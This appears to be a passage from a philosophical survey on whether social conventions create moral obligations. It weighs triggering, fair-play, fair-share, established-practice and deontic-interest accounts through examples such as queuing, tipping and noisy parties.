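Monti accepts that conventions trigger obligations in both of these ways, but he thinks they do something more. People who share a norm make demands of one another and blame those who fall short. In cases of coordination, these demands and this blame seem to make no difference. Drivers would have just as much reason to keep right if everyone did so out of habit and nobody complained, because they could still predict where the oncoming cars would be. Lewis similarly thinks the highway patrol's penalties are superfluous when they agree with the convention and outweighed when they go against it.

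That seems right on the roads. But Monti thinks many patterns of behaviour that would not bind anyone as mere habits do bind people who hold one another to them. Queuing could be an example. Imagine a town where people usually board buses in order of arrival but don't mind when someone skips ahead. A visitor who skips ahead there seems to do nothing wrong. In London he would be doing something wrong, although people there board in the same order. If coordination were the only source of the obligation, he would have it in both places or in neither.

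Defenders of the triggering account can reply that mutual accountability is one of the circumstances. When Londoners complain about queue-jumpers, they encourage one another to rely on the queue, and nobody in the easy-going town does this. Monti admits that his objection is less clear-cut when applied to reliance, because a convention may justify expectations that a habit would not. People in the easy-going town have also made it plain that they don't mind waiting a little longer, and it is hard to wrong someone by doing something she doesn't mind. So the two places differ in morally relevant ways even if holding people accountable doesn't create obligations by itself.

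This reply is weaker if it rests only on hurt feelings. Some people take deep offence at mixed-race couples, but that gives the couples no duty to separate. Offence seems to carry much weight only when it is warranted. Resentment of a queue-jumper may be warranted because he has made people late. If he has done them no harm, it is warranted only if he had some other obligation not to push in, and the defender still has to explain where that obligation came from.

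Monti also objects that people cannot usually escape a convention by announcing that they will not follow it. Suppose a man tells everyone at the bus stop, every evening, that he is going to board first. Nobody can reasonably expect him to wait his turn, so he violates no justified expectation when he pushes in, but he still seems to wrong the people ahead of him.

This counts heavily against the idea that the only wrong is disappointing people's expectations of that particular man, but less against the triggering account as a whole. A driver who announces that he will use the wrong side of the road has given fair warning but still endangers everyone else. The people at the bus stop can't do much with their warning either, because they decided when to leave work on the assumption that commuters in general queue, and by the time they learn of an exception it is too late to leave earlier. Even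 if the man had told them a week before, avoiding him would have taken some trouble. Whether he may put them to that trouble is close to the question we started with, so the reliance account gives only part of the answer.

An early warning does seem to remove the obligation when others can adjust without loss. If Thomas says at breakfast that he would like to search the south that evening, and Owen is happy to go north, nobody loses any wood. But this is not true of every convention. Suppose that grown-up children in some town ring their parents on Sundays, and a son tells his mother in January that he will not ring this year. She has plenty of time to make other plans, but many people would think that he still owes her the calls. Monti cites David Owens's argument that triggering cannot explain some of the obligations that conventions create within families, and this may be one of them.

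The best reply is probably to stop appealing to causes and treat the son like the citizen who has a reason to honour the President. The son ought to show his mother some affection, and in that town people show it by ringing on Sundays. This reply still follows the Standard Model. But if he can show affection just as well by writing long letters, then under the model he has a duty to do one or the other, whereas the convention requires him to ring.

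### Why obligations vary from place to place

Lovett has two objections to the idea that we should comply with norms only when we have independent moral reasons to do what they require. First, he thinks it would be wrong not to tip waiters at expensive New York restaurants, even though they earn much more than he does, so a duty to keep waiters out of poverty can't explain why we ought to tip them. Second, independent reasons should be the same everywhere, since "moral reality is not made of different stuff in Nanjing and Newcastle," but the duties to queue and to stay out of a grown-up relative's love life hold in some places and not in others.

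The tipping example rules out one independent duty as the explanation, but there are others. Restaurants in New York set their waiters' wages on the assumption that customers will tip, and waiters take the jobs on the same assumption. A diner who knows this and leaves nothing gets the service for less than everyone involved was counting on. This explanation doesn't depend on the waiter being poor. It also explains why there is no such duty in Tokyo, where nobody sets wages or chooses jobs in the expectation of tips. It has more trouble with the precise amount, since it is not obvious that a waiter who gets 15 per cent has a serious grievance. Defenders of the triggering account may say that Lovett is too strict about the amount, and many diners would agree.

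A triggering account should lead us to expect variation in what people ought to do. In Schroeder's example, one person has promised to meet Sally at Plato's Diner at noon, and another has promised to meet April at Ben's Chili Bowl. They ought to go to different restaurants, but nobody concludes that morality is different for each of them, since both ought to keep their promises. Schroeder points out that if the Standard Model covers every case, any difference between what two people ought to do must come from something they both ought to do. This is not moral relativism, which *Foundations for Moral Relativism* distinguishes from the view that one universal norm leads to different conclusions in different circumstances.

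Obligations can vary like this within a single street. In *Limited Conventions about Morals*, Marinus Ferreira (2017) points out that customers in a shop queue to get served, and anyone who pushes to the front frustrates the rest. In a crowded bar, people go straight to the counter and try to catch the barkeeper's eye, and someone who tries to queue may never get a drink. Ferreira argues that moral principles often rule out some ways of acting but leave others open, and that conventions settle which of these to follow. A principle of considering other customers, for instance, requires you not to frustrate their efforts to get served, but you can't work out what that involves until you know how people in the room go about it.

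The family case is harder, because an aunt who asks about her nephew's love life does not usually upset any plans. Here too, the convention may affect what her questions mean, and so whether they breach the duty everyone has not to treat relatives with contempt. The questions can be a sign of concern in Nanjing, where people expect them from their elders, but in Newcastle, where people don't, they can suggest that she thinks he can't run his own life.

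A defender of this view who can always find another duty may seem to be cheating, and one way of finding duties would be cheating. Enoch discusses requests, which seem to create reasons from nothing. If I ask you to read a draft of my paper, you may gain a reason to read it. One could say that you already had a conditional reason, to read the draft if I asked, and that my request triggered it. Enoch is inclined to accept something like this, but insists that requests are a very special case. If we apply the same method to norms, we can say that everyone has a standing duty to do what other people accept that they ought to do. Every conventional obligation then fits the Standard Model. But this standing duty is the moral premise we were looking for when we asked how acceptance could lead to obligation. It needs its own defence, unlike the duty not to endanger people, whose point anyone can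 see without knowing about conventions.

The triggering account is informative only where we can identify the duty being triggered, such as not hurting people, not wrecking plans we encouraged them to make, or not treating them with contempt. It covers driving, most queuing and a good deal of tipping, but it explains less when a breach does no damage. Lovett mentions that London buses are frequent, so outside the rush hour there is usually room for everyone. Suppose a man walks past eight people waiting in line for a half-empty bus, gets on first and takes one of many free seats. Nobody is late or has to stand. If he has nevertheless done something wrong, it may be because the other eight held back for one another's sake and he did not.

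## Fairness to those who comply

Suppose eight people are waiting in line for a half-empty bus, and a man walks past them straight to the door. Any of them could have done the same. Some philosophers think he can wrong them by using a freedom they denied themselves, even if nobody gets home later as a result.

H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the idea in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). Hart says that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to "a similar submission" from those who have benefited. Those who benefit have this obligation even if they never promised anything, and they owe it to their fellow cooperators even where officials enforce the rules. According to the course notes *Hart on Natural Rights*, Hart thinks such duties are justified because they make people's freedom equal again.

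John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 and called it the duty of fair play. A. John Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, compares the two versions. In Rawls's version, a person ought to do her part when:

1. there is an active scheme of cooperation that benefits its members;
2. cooperating costs each of them something, or at least restricts their liberty;
3. someone who knows that the others will do their part can share the benefits without doing his own;
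4. she has accepted the benefits, whereas Hart mentions only benefiting;
5. the scheme is just.

Rawls also assumes that the benefits depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, but Simmons thinks this condition is unnecessary. He imagines a community that keeps up its water pressure by banning lawn-watering in the evening, even though half the members could water their lawns without lowering it. The plan is inefficient, but a member who turns on his sprinkler while his neighbours hold back still treats them unfairly. If Simmons is right, a breach can be unfair without doing damage, and the man at the half-empty bus may have wronged the other eight after all.

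Simmons doubts the fifth condition too. Even criminals in a conspiracy seem able to treat one another unfairly. If the worry is that people who get less than a fair share of the benefits should not carry a full share of the burdens, we can reduce their burdens in proportion. A scheme's injustice is still a reason to oppose it, one that may outweigh the duty of fair play.

### Ten parties

Suppose ten boat owners fish the same bay. An owner who holds back for a season loses catch worth 5 but leaves more fish to breed, which is worth 1 to every owner, including the one who held back. If *k* of the others hold back, an owner gets *k* by fishing as usual and *k* + 1 − 5 = *k* − 4 by holding back.

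| Others who hold back | You hold back | You fish as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |

If all ten hold back, each gains 5. A lone defector gains 9, a lone complier loses 4, and if nobody holds back, everyone gets 0. Whatever the others do, you are better off by 4 if you fish as usual.

An owner never gains by holding back, however many others comply, so this is not a coordination problem. In the town with two systems of weights, each trader benefited from using system A once enough of the others did. Nor is the rule a convention in Lewis's sense, because each owner would rather be the one who breaks it. As C. M. Melenovsky (2017) explains in *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, people who follow a coordinating convention do better by following it themselves, whereas people in a cooperative practice gain because the others follow the rules.

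Each owner therefore gains by fishing as usual, but when all of them do, they end up with nothing instead of 5 each. A fine of more than 4 would make holding back the more profitable choice. The fairness argument is meant to give the owners a reason to hold back even where nobody can fine them. When nine hold back and one does not, the nine end up with 4 each and the defector with 9, all of which comes from their restraint.

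Concern for other people's welfare is also a reason to hold back, but it applies too widely. An owner who holds back alone loses 4 while the other nine gain 9 in total, so an impartial benefactor would hold back even if nobody else did. Fairness does not require holding back alone, because the owner has gained nothing from anyone else's restraint and so owes none in return. Fairness can therefore explain why the duty depends on what other people do, though it is harder to say how many of them can defect before the duty lapses.

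### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick rejects the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, some of your neighbours find a public address system and start broadcasting music, news and funny stories. They assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults, including you, one day a year to run it. Your turn comes after 138 days, and you have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you need not take it, since you may have known all along that 364 days of entertainment were not worth giving up one of your own.

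The same thing could happen in the bay. Suppose one owner cares so little about the fish stock that each act of restraint is worth only 0.4 to him. If all ten owners hold back, he ends up with 4 − 5, or −1, and would be better off without the scheme. But if he fishes as usual, he gets 3.6 from the others' restraint, so on Hart's wording he has benefited and ought to hold back. That seems too much to ask of someone who never wanted the scheme.

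Nozick suggests that the principle should at least require a person's benefits to outweigh the burden of his share. He doesn't think this makes the principle acceptable, because someone who barely gains would still have to do as much as the enthusiasts. Simmons replies that a fair share need not be an equal one. The reluctant neighbour might owe an hour of broadcasting, while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half.

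Nozick's deeper complaint is that nobody should be able to put other people in debt by thrusting benefits on them. He says a group cannot throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Simmons agrees, but he thinks Nozick has overlooked Rawls's fourth condition, that the person must have accepted the benefit. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the man has received a benefit without accepting it. To accept a benefit, Simmons says, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

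Simmons uses the case of Jones to argue that accepting benefits is not just a way of consenting to the rules, so the principle is not superfluous. Jones's neighbours vote to dig a well because the piped water has turned yellow, and Jones angrily announces that he will have nothing to do with it. Once the well is working, he takes home some of its water every night, an amount nobody will miss. He has clearly refused his consent, but he does seem to owe his share of the cost.

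Jones could easily have left the well alone. Many other benefits are what Simmons calls "open", meaning that people cannot avoid them without considerable inconvenience. You could escape the broadcasts only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Simmons thinks people can accept an open benefit only if they know that it comes from others' cooperation, do not regard it as forced on them, and think it worth the burdens. Most of the owners in the bay would rather have the scheme and its burdens than no scheme, so they would meet the last condition, but the owner who values restraint at 0.4 would not.

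Simmons describes a man named Willie, who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his weekends on the landscaping that the residents' council has assigned him. The council would probably call him a free rider. Simmons thinks this would be a mistake. Nobody would expect Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood eight hours a day and enjoys it just as much, to do the weeding, and Simmons thinks Willie is no different from Sam.

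The comparison is persuasive, but it means that the principle applies to few social norms, because most of their benefits are open. A young man who is good at pushing through crowds may sincerely prefer to board buses without queuing, as people do in Rome. On Simmons's account he has not accepted the benefits of queuing, so fairness gives him no reason to wait his turn in London. People who have never thought about queues also avoid the obligation, because they do not know that they benefit from other people's restraint, and it is odd that someone could avoid an obligation by not paying attention.

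George Klosko drops the requirement of acceptance for goods that people need to lead decent lives, such as national defence, the rule of law and protection from deadly diseases. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025) he calls these goods indispensable. For nearly everyone, the benefits outweigh the burden of contributing, so few people can credibly say that they would rather do without them, and it would be unacceptable to let the schemes that provide them collapse. Nozick's broadcasts are not indispensable, and Klosko says much the same of public radio in the United States. His local station asks listeners for $10 a month, but some of them don't think it is worth that much, and they could all live without it.

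This is a good answer to Nozick, but Klosko is mainly interested in why people should obey the law. A decent life does not depend on bus queues or 20 per cent tips, so his version of the principle does not apply to them.

### Repaying people in another way

Suppose someone has accepted the benefits and ought to give something back. Monti asks why he has to do it by following the norm. On the fairness account, everyone already has a duty to reciprocate, and following the norm is supposed to be how they do so. The account therefore follows the Standard Model, and Monti thinks it fails in two ways.

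First, following a norm may benefit nobody. If people in a district accept a norm against even harmless trespassing, a landowner benefits when others stay off her land. But if her own trespassing would have been harmless, it is hard to see how staying off their land benefits them.

Second, there may be other ways to reciprocate. Monti imagines a neighbourhood where everyone is supposed to help clean the park on the first Sunday of the month. A well-known artist uses the park every day, though he could easily avoid it, but he skips the cleaning because he would rather play football. To repay his neighbours he makes art around the neighbourhood, which is a considerable sacrifice for him and gives them far more pleasure than his cleaning would. Some of them still blame him for not cleaning. Monti says they may be right that he ought to clean, but not because he has failed to reciprocate.

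Klosko discusses a similar case, which he takes from Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown. John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday, and he repays them with cakes. Klosko thinks the neighbours may decide whether cakes are a fair return. If they say no, John can negotiate or run somewhere else. When people can't avoid a benefit but could live without it, they often have more freedom to choose how to repay it. But when the benefit is indispensable, Klosko thinks they generally have to follow the rules.

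Klosko's example is Alicia, who has to begin two years of military service at 18 and offers to make documentaries about the army instead. People tend to overrate their own contributions and to judge in their own favour, so Alicia is badly placed to say whether her films are a fair exchange. If she may choose her contribution, so may everyone else, and the country could end up without an army. If the army needs only half of those eligible, something like a lottery should decide who is excused, because a person who excuses herself takes a benefit that others have as much claim to. The army may be biased as well, so Klosko would have citizens settle the rules democratically.

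By this reasoning, Monti's artist should have asked his neighbours before he swapped cleaning for art. But they may not have asked him before they decided how to clean the park. Klosko himself describes neighbours who trim the trees on their street and then tell Clara to paint the firehouse in return. He thinks this is unfair to her, partly because she had no say. People rarely vote on social norms, so his case for following the rules is weaker for norms than for laws.

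Hart's wording suggests another answer to Monti. The others have a right to a similar submission, which need not be a benefit of equal value. The landowner who refrains from harmless trespass accepts the same limit on her freedom as her neighbours do. The artist works harder than any of his neighbours, but unlike them he has kept the freedom to choose his contribution. This explains the trespassing case well but is less convincing for the artist, because the neighbours who love his work have little reason to mind which Sunday he spends on it.

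### Doing one's share

Lovett thinks that the principle goes wrong in requiring people to benefit at all. He has never been a waiter and gets little or nothing from the tipping norm in New York, but he thinks it binds him all the same. He keeps Rawls's idea of a fair share and changes what it is a share of. Lovett argues as follows:

1. We have many collective obligations.
2. Setting up and maintaining good norms is often the most reliable way to meet them.
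3. If a group ought to bring something about, it ought to take the most reliable means. So we collectively ought to maintain good norms.
4. When a group ought to do something, each member ought to do her fair share of it.
5. Doing one's fair share to maintain a norm means internalising it, which involves complying with it and holding others to it.

A collective obligation is one that people hold together. If a log has fallen on a stranger and it takes five people to lift it, none of the five bystanders has a duty to lift it, since none of them can do it alone, but the five together do. Lovett borrows another case from Derek Parfit. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and each of a thousand people at a nearby banquet has a pint of water to pour into a cart. No single pint makes a noticeable difference, but the banqueters do wrong if they leave the cart empty. Lovett thinks we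 have such obligations whenever a goal is morally very serious and we have to coordinate to achieve it, but he has no general account of which goals are serious enough.

The second step is about human psychology. People favour themselves and their friends, and even someone who wants only her fair share can't work out what that is without knowing what others are taking. Norms help with both problems, because people feel strongly about following them and can predict that others will. Lovett cites an experiment in which three-year-olds watched an adult use a wooden bat to push a block into a gutter. When a puppet got the block there by tilting the table, the children told it off, although nobody had taught them a rule. Lovett also uses this evidence against Valentini's theory of agency respect.

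In London, the relevant collective obligation is to distribute places on buses fairly. A queue does this by evening out the time people spend waiting. The Romans may have an obligation to establish a queuing norm, but until they do, none of them has a duty to queue. In families, the two goals are to help people shape their own lives and to allow relatives to be close. English norms favour the first and Chinese norms the second, and Lovett thinks both strike an acceptable balance.

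Lovett decides whether a norm is good enough to bind people by asking whether its goal would be less well served if the norm disappeared and its most likely replacement, if any, took over. This test is demanding for his own example of tipping, whose goal is that waiters earn enough. If New Yorkers stopped tipping, restaurants might have to raise wages to keep their staff, and waiters might do just as well, in which case the tipping norm would fail. If wages would stay low, the norm passes, but then a diner's duty to tip depends on a forecast about the labour market.

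Lovett considers four challenges. The first is that everyone who shares the collective obligation seems to have the same complaint against a queue-jumper, yet he especially wrongs the people in the queue. Lovett replies that we owe it to people not to foreseeably harm them through our wrongdoing. A drunk driver wrongs everyone on his route by putting them at risk, but he more seriously wrongs the person he hits. Likewise, a queue-jumper harms the people he delays.

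This works at rush hour, but not when the bus is half empty and nobody is delayed. On Lovett's broad view of harm, I harm you if I secretly borrow your barbecue at a campsite and put it back before you return, because you have an interest in controlling what happens to it. The eight people in the queue may have a similar interest in controlling who goes ahead of them, but it is hard to see why unless the queue already gave them a right to their places.

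The second challenge is that some norms seem binding but pointless. Visitors to an Oxford or Cambridge college should stand while someone reads grace, even if standing achieves nothing. Lovett answers that rituals bring groups together, and that taking off one's hat in church expresses respect for a religion. This doesn't commit him to saying that you owe your neighbours a day of broadcasting, because relieving their boredom is not a morally serious goal. His reply to Nozick therefore doesn't depend on whether you accepted anything, though it relies on a notion of seriousness that he leaves open.

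The third challenge concerns secret violations. If a man pockets some cash without declaring it and nobody finds out, he does nothing to weaken the norm of paying taxes. Lovett replies that our share is to internalise the norm, and that someone who had internalised it would not cheat even in secret. That seems too strong, since people sometimes give in to temptation and break rules they sincerely accept. The reply also places the wrong mainly in the man's attitude, when the natural complaint is that he kept money that others in his position handed over.

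The last challenge is close to Monti's objection about the artist. Waiters at expensive restaurants are already well paid, so a diner might do more for low-paid workers by tipping elsewhere. Lovett can easily answer that the duty is to help maintain the norm, which nobody does by breaking it. But suppose someone spends all his money on advertisements urging people to tip, and never tips. He does far more for the norm than an ordinary diner. Lovett concedes that the fair share theory does not explain what he does wrong. He suggests that a person who holds others to a norm he ignores is treating them as his inferiors, like a scruffy man who criticises his colleagues' clothes. Lovett thinks such cases are too rare to matter much. He also thinks hypocrisy cannot be the general explanation of why breaking norms is wrong, because most people who break norms don't insist that others keep them.

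### What contributors can claim

Seumas Miller's theory of institutions also starts from collective obligations. He thinks organisations such as schools and police forces exist to meet these obligations, and that people who take on roles in them ought to follow the norms that define those roles. Lovett objects that Miller does not explain why a role should bind the person in it, and offers the duty to do one's fair share as the explanation.

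Melenovsky stays closer to Hart. People who take part in a cooperative practice both benefit from it and contribute to it. The principle of fair play covers what they owe as beneficiaries. Melenovsky adds a Principle of Legitimate Expectations, which says that contributors have a claim to the benefits that the rules entitle them to expect. You may know that a certain man always cuts in line, but the rules still entitle you to expect him to wait. This helps with the commuter who announces every evening that he will board first, because his warning changes what people can predict but not what the rules entitle them to expect.

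The account also explains who has a complaint when you jump a queue. Everyone who queues has a claim to the general benefit of living among people who queue, but only the customers ahead of you in a coffee shop have a claim to the specific benefit of being served before you. Melenovsky can therefore say that you wrong those customers in particular, without having to show that you harm them. That gives the people at the half-empty bus a better case than Lovett's reply does.

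Lovett's objection concerns what makes a practice just enough to create such claims. If it has to help people meet a collective obligation, he says, Melenovsky's view becomes the same as his own. If it only has to avoid violating rights or making extreme demands, pointless rules will qualify. Lovett doubts that the ban on carrying more than 100 millilitres of liquid onto a plane does much for safety, and he does not think that passengers who obey it have a claim on others to obey it too.

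Melenovsky's paper suggests that the practice must be morally justified, a condition that would probably deal with this. A rule that restricts travellers for no good reason would not qualify. Lovett could reply that this condition brings the two views closer together, but they would still differ on why the people in a queue have a claim. Melenovsky's view is that they have one because they have done their part.

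Melenovsky uses the same condition to answer Nozick. The broadcasting rota interferes with people's lives even though volunteers could provide the entertainment just as well. But people waiting for service need some norm to settle whose turn it is, and queuing is a reliable and egalitarian one.

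## The need for some shared rule

People waiting for the same service could go in order of arrival or of age, or they could draw lots. They need some way of deciding, and several would be fair enough. Perhaps the one they already accept binds them because it meets that need. T. M. Scanlon defends a view like this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he calls it the Principle of Established Practices. Monti divides it into four clauses:

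1. An activity needs some principle to govern it.
2. More than one principle would do the job in a way that nobody could reasonably reject.
3. People in the community generally accept one of these principles.
4. It is therefore wrong to violate that one.

The phrase "reasonably reject" comes from Scanlon's general theory of right and wrong. In that theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Roughly, someone can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her heavily and an alternative would not burden anyone else as much.

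Suppose the front rooms in two towns look straight onto the pavement. In the first town, people leave their curtains open in the evening, and passers-by keep their eyes on the street. In the second, passers-by may look at whatever they can see, and people who want privacy close their curtains. If a town had neither rule, a family eating supper would not know whether strangers would take open curtains as an invitation to watch, and strangers would not know whether a glance would offend. So a town needs some rule. Under the first town's rule, passers-by must mind where they look, and under the second's, residents who want privacy lose their view of the street. Both burdens are small, and anyone can spend an evening unobserved under either rule, so nobody could reasonably reject either, though they could reasonably reject a rule that let strangers peer round closed curtains.

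A man from the second town moves to the first and stands on the pavement watching families eat. On Scanlon's principle he does wrong, although he would have done nothing wrong at home. He never agreed to the rule. He may not benefit from it, since he closes his own curtains out of habit, so the principle of fair play would have trouble explaining his obligation. Scanlon's principle is meant to explain how a rule that most but not all people accept can bind everyone. It does not make the rules of slavery binding, because slaves could reasonably reject them even if they were too frightened to do so.

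Monti's version leaves out a qualification. In the wording that Dougherty (2016) quotes in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, it is wrong to violate the accepted principle "simply because this suits one's convenience". A passer-by who looks through a window because he smells smoke is not acting simply for convenience, and perhaps neither is a campaigner who openly breaks a rule to persuade the town to adopt a better one.

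Small customs are a less clear case, because a college could manage well with no rule about standing for grace. *All Together Now* defends the related view that people need a whole system of social institutions, but not each of its rules. Any norm in the system is then presumed to create a pro tanto obligation, unless following it has morally objectionable effects in typical cases. The paper compares this with law. If a country needs some legal system and has a reasonably just one, a particular law can bind people even if no one has shown that the country needed that law.

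This makes obligations rather easy to create. Suppose the men in an office hold one another to a norm against brown shoes. The norm does no serious harm, but it is hard to see how our need for families, property and promises could give anyone a duty to follow it.

### One breach at a time

Monti's first objection to Scanlon is that the value of a practice is a reason to support it, which is different from a reason to comply with it. If a town needs a rule about windows, people there ought to establish one and avoid destroying it. But one man's staring will not destroy the rule, just as most breaches do not destroy most practices.

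Lovett could reply that each of us owes a fair share of the effort to uphold a needed norm, even if our own contribution makes no perceptible difference. But then the obligation comes from fairness, and the need only explains why there is a burden to share. Another reply is that the man has harmed the family he watched, who left their curtains open because they trusted people not to look. But that is a triggering explanation, and it doesn't cover harmless breaches, such as jumping the queue for a half-empty bus.

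Scanlon's general theory suggests a better reply, because it assesses the principle that would permit an act, not just the act's effects on one occasion. If everyone were permitted to ignore the rule about windows whenever they liked, residents could not rely on it, so they could reasonably reject that permission. This reasoning covers harmless breaches too. But it will persuade only people who accept that way of assessing acts. Others will ask why the results of a general permission should count against a man who is the only one using it.

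### The good of being bound

Monti also considers another reading of the first clause, on which people need one another to be obligated, not merely to act as if they were. David Owens gives a theory of why they might need this in "Wrong by Convention" (2017), where he compares certain duties between parents and children with traffic rules. Both depend on convention, but we have traffic rules for their results, whereas Owens thinks having the family duties is partly good in itself.

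Owens develops the idea in *Bound by Convention* (2022). Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, quotes his remark that his daughter usually needs it to be "a point of loyalty between us" that he helps her. Owens believes it is good for both of them that he is obliged to help, even though a loving father helps out of affection and seldom thinks about duty. He calls this a deontic interest, an interest in having certain rights and obligations for their own sake.

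The obligations serve this interest only if they are socially recognised. A father could invent rules for his own household, but they would lack the richness and stability of rules that a whole society shares. According to Monti, Owens says that the rules of Italian family life bind Italians because people in Italy recognise them, and that nobody could benefit from being bound without that recognition.

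Friendship is similar. According to a review of Owens's earlier book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, part of what we want in a friend is someone who is bound to us. Owens also applies the idea to neighbourliness and hospitality. Suppose that people in a village have a duty to feed any traveller who knocks. A host who brings out soup is treating the stranger as a guest, and one who shuts the door insults him. Without that duty, the soup would be kind, but it would not have the same meaning. Our social world would be poorer without rules of hospitality, even if nobody went hungry. A description of *Bound by Convention* on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site contrasts rules like these with the convention of accepting dollar bills, which people follow because money is so useful.

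This view can explain some cases that are difficult for other accounts, such as harmless trespass. Healey, who criticises Owens in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, reports Owens's explanation that the owner of a field has an interest in controlling what counts as wronging her, beyond any interest in pleasure, knowledge or control over her life. Where there is a convention of property, crossing her field without permission wrongs her even if it does her no harm. In *Liberty, Equality, Authority* (2026), Owens says that property also serves an interest in identifying with things.

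But bad rules can give life meaning too. Testini discusses honour cultures, whose norms require or permit violence in response to an insult. These norms have lasted for centuries, shape people's identities and guide their behaviour in many situations. If people have a deontic interest in being bound by them, Owens's theory seems to imply that they ought to fight. Owens denies that duelling codes serve any values, but Testini finds this puzzling, because the Irish code of 1777 was explicitly meant to protect honour and limit harm. He thinks Owens probably has to add that a norm binds only if following it is also good in some more ordinary way. That seems sensible, although it brings Owens closer to the accounts he rejects.

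### The wrong kind of reason

Monti's second objection is that Scanlon and Owens give the wrong kind of reason for thinking that an obligation exists. If someone offers you a million pounds to believe that the moon is hollow, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but the money is no evidence that the moon is hollow. Similarly, if it would be good for you to be accountable for something, that is a reason to make you accountable, but it does not show that you already are.

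In Monti's example, a neighbour named Ann demands that he keep flowers on his balcony. The building has no such norm, but Ann argues that it would be valuable for the residents to be accountable to one another for having flowers. Monti can agree with her and still deny that he owes it to her to keep them. He thinks the same is true if the value is of the kind Owens describes. Even if it would be good in itself for Monti to be blameworthy for his bare balcony, it does not follow that he is.

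Scanlon would agree about the flowers, because nobody in the building accepts the rule yet. Monti therefore looks at what acceptance adds. In his example, the building has a norm against parties after 8 p.m., though a 10 p.m. rule would have been just as good. On Scanlon's principle, acceptance explains why residents are bound by the first rule and not the second. But Monti says acceptance only breaks the tie between the two rules, and that the value of being accountable still has to create the obligation.

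Tiebreakers can matter more than this suggests. If two patients have equal claims to the last dose of a drug and a doctor tosses a coin, the winner becomes entitled to the dose. But the toss has this effect only because each patient already had a claim. If Monti is right, the value of being accountable does not create even a weak obligation, so there is no tie for wide acceptance of a norm to break.

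Scanlon's best answer is to deny that the reason is the wrong kind. On his theory, what we owe others depends on which principles they could reasonably reject, and that depends partly on how they would fare if everyone were free to ignore a rule. A resident who needs to sleep has a reason to object to a principle that lets people hold parties whenever they like. Monti's objection would then count against Scanlon's whole theory of morality and would need more support than the balcony case provides.

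In *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, Nieswandt discusses a different objection with a confusingly similar name, the "wrong reason objection". According to this objection, explaining a wrong by the value of a practice leaves out the person wronged, such as the family behind the window. Scanlon could reply that the family have their own reasons to reject a principle that permits staring.

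Valentini had asked how facts about what is good for us and what promotes it could ever give us a duty. According to Testini, Owens gives a different answer from those above, which is that a reason is something that makes sense of an action and need not be a step in good reasoning. Once we see how obligations of friendship improve people's lives, it makes sense that people take themselves to be bound by them and act accordingly.

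Testini thinks this shows too little. He distinguishes a reason's justifying weight, which helps make an act permissible, from its requiring weight, which helps make the act obligatory. Wanting to make a stranger happy can justify giving him your afternoon, but it does not oblige you to. He thinks deontic interests also have only justifying weight, so they make it permissible, but not obligatory, for people to accept a norm and treat it as binding.

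His example of altruism is open to question, because a stranger's need can oblige you to help when he is drowning and you are holding a rope. But his need to get out of the water obliges you then, not the good of your being obliged, so the example doesn't help Owens.

Testini then imagines two tourists who walk into a Hindu temple with their shoes on. One wants to follow the local rules but doesn't know this one, while the other knows the rule and doesn't care. If norms bind only people who have accepted them, the first tourist has broken a rule that binds her and the second has not, so the well-meaning tourist seems more to blame. Testini thinks Valentini handles this case better, because she can say that the second tourist disrespects other people's commitments.

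This is a serious problem if Owens thinks that people have to opt in, but he writes that they can be subject to a system of conventional norms without having chosen to be. Testini quotes this claim and doubts that Owens's theory can support it.

Owens could support it in the case of families. A father already has a duty to care about what his daughter needs. If she needs to be able to count on his help as her due, he ought not to treat it as a favour he might withdraw. He then has a duty he did not choose, and the argument avoids the wrong kind of reason because it starts from a duty he already had. But that makes it another triggering explanation, which Owens wanted to avoid. It also doesn't cover the tourist, who has no such relationship with the people in the temple.

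### Settling what morality leaves open

Dougherty also thinks a convention can settle a question that has several acceptable answers, but he does not think the need to settle it makes the answer binding. Suppose a neighbourhood has no norm about noisy parties. Noise is fine at 8 p.m. and wrong at 3 a.m., but there is no exact second at which it becomes wrong. At half past eleven, it may be indeterminate whether the party is permissible, meaning that there is no fact of the matter.

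That is uncomfortable for everyone. A conscientious host has to choose a time arbitrarily and may suspect that she is favouring herself. Her neighbours do not know whether to resent her. Dougherty compares them to people who suspect, but are not sure, that someone has run over their pet.

Now suppose that Jones happens to end her party at midnight. Smith does the same the next week, then Bloggs, and it becomes the pattern. Dougherty thinks this changes nothing morally if the neighbours only put up with it grudgingly. But if they all come to regard midnight as the way things are done and stop thinking that earlier noise deserves resentment, and they all know this, then parties until midnight become permissible and later ones become wrong. By endorsing the convention, the neighbours have given up their claims against noise before midnight and taken on an obligation not to make any afterwards,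 as they could also have done by a unanimous vote at a residents' meeting.

Monti's objections do not apply to this argument, because the obligation comes from something people have done and not from the value of having the obligation. But it is less clear that people have done enough to create one. Owens describes promising as taking on an obligation by communicating the intention to do so. Someone who has just come to believe that midnight parties are acceptable may have no such intention, and may think she never had a claim to give up. Dougherty's explanation works best for people who realise that the matter was open and are content to let the convention settle it.

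Dougherty sets limits on what the convention can do. It settles the question only in that neighbourhood. It may have no effect if it is unjust, because members of an oppressed group do not normally give up their claims by absorbing the idea that they should defer to others. It also cannot make an act permissible if the doubt about the act does not concern claims that people can waive. For example, if it is indeterminate whether a fetus at some stage is a person, a community cannot make abortion at that stage determinately permissible by agreeing not to object, though its members could still bind themselves not to punish or condemn anyone for it.

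For social norms, the most important limit of Dougherty's argument is that it does not change what people who disagree owe or are owed, unless they accept that the majority should decide such things. A majority cannot waive a light sleeper's claims for her, or take on obligations for someone who wants to dance until two in the morning. Scanlon's principle, by contrast, would bind them both.

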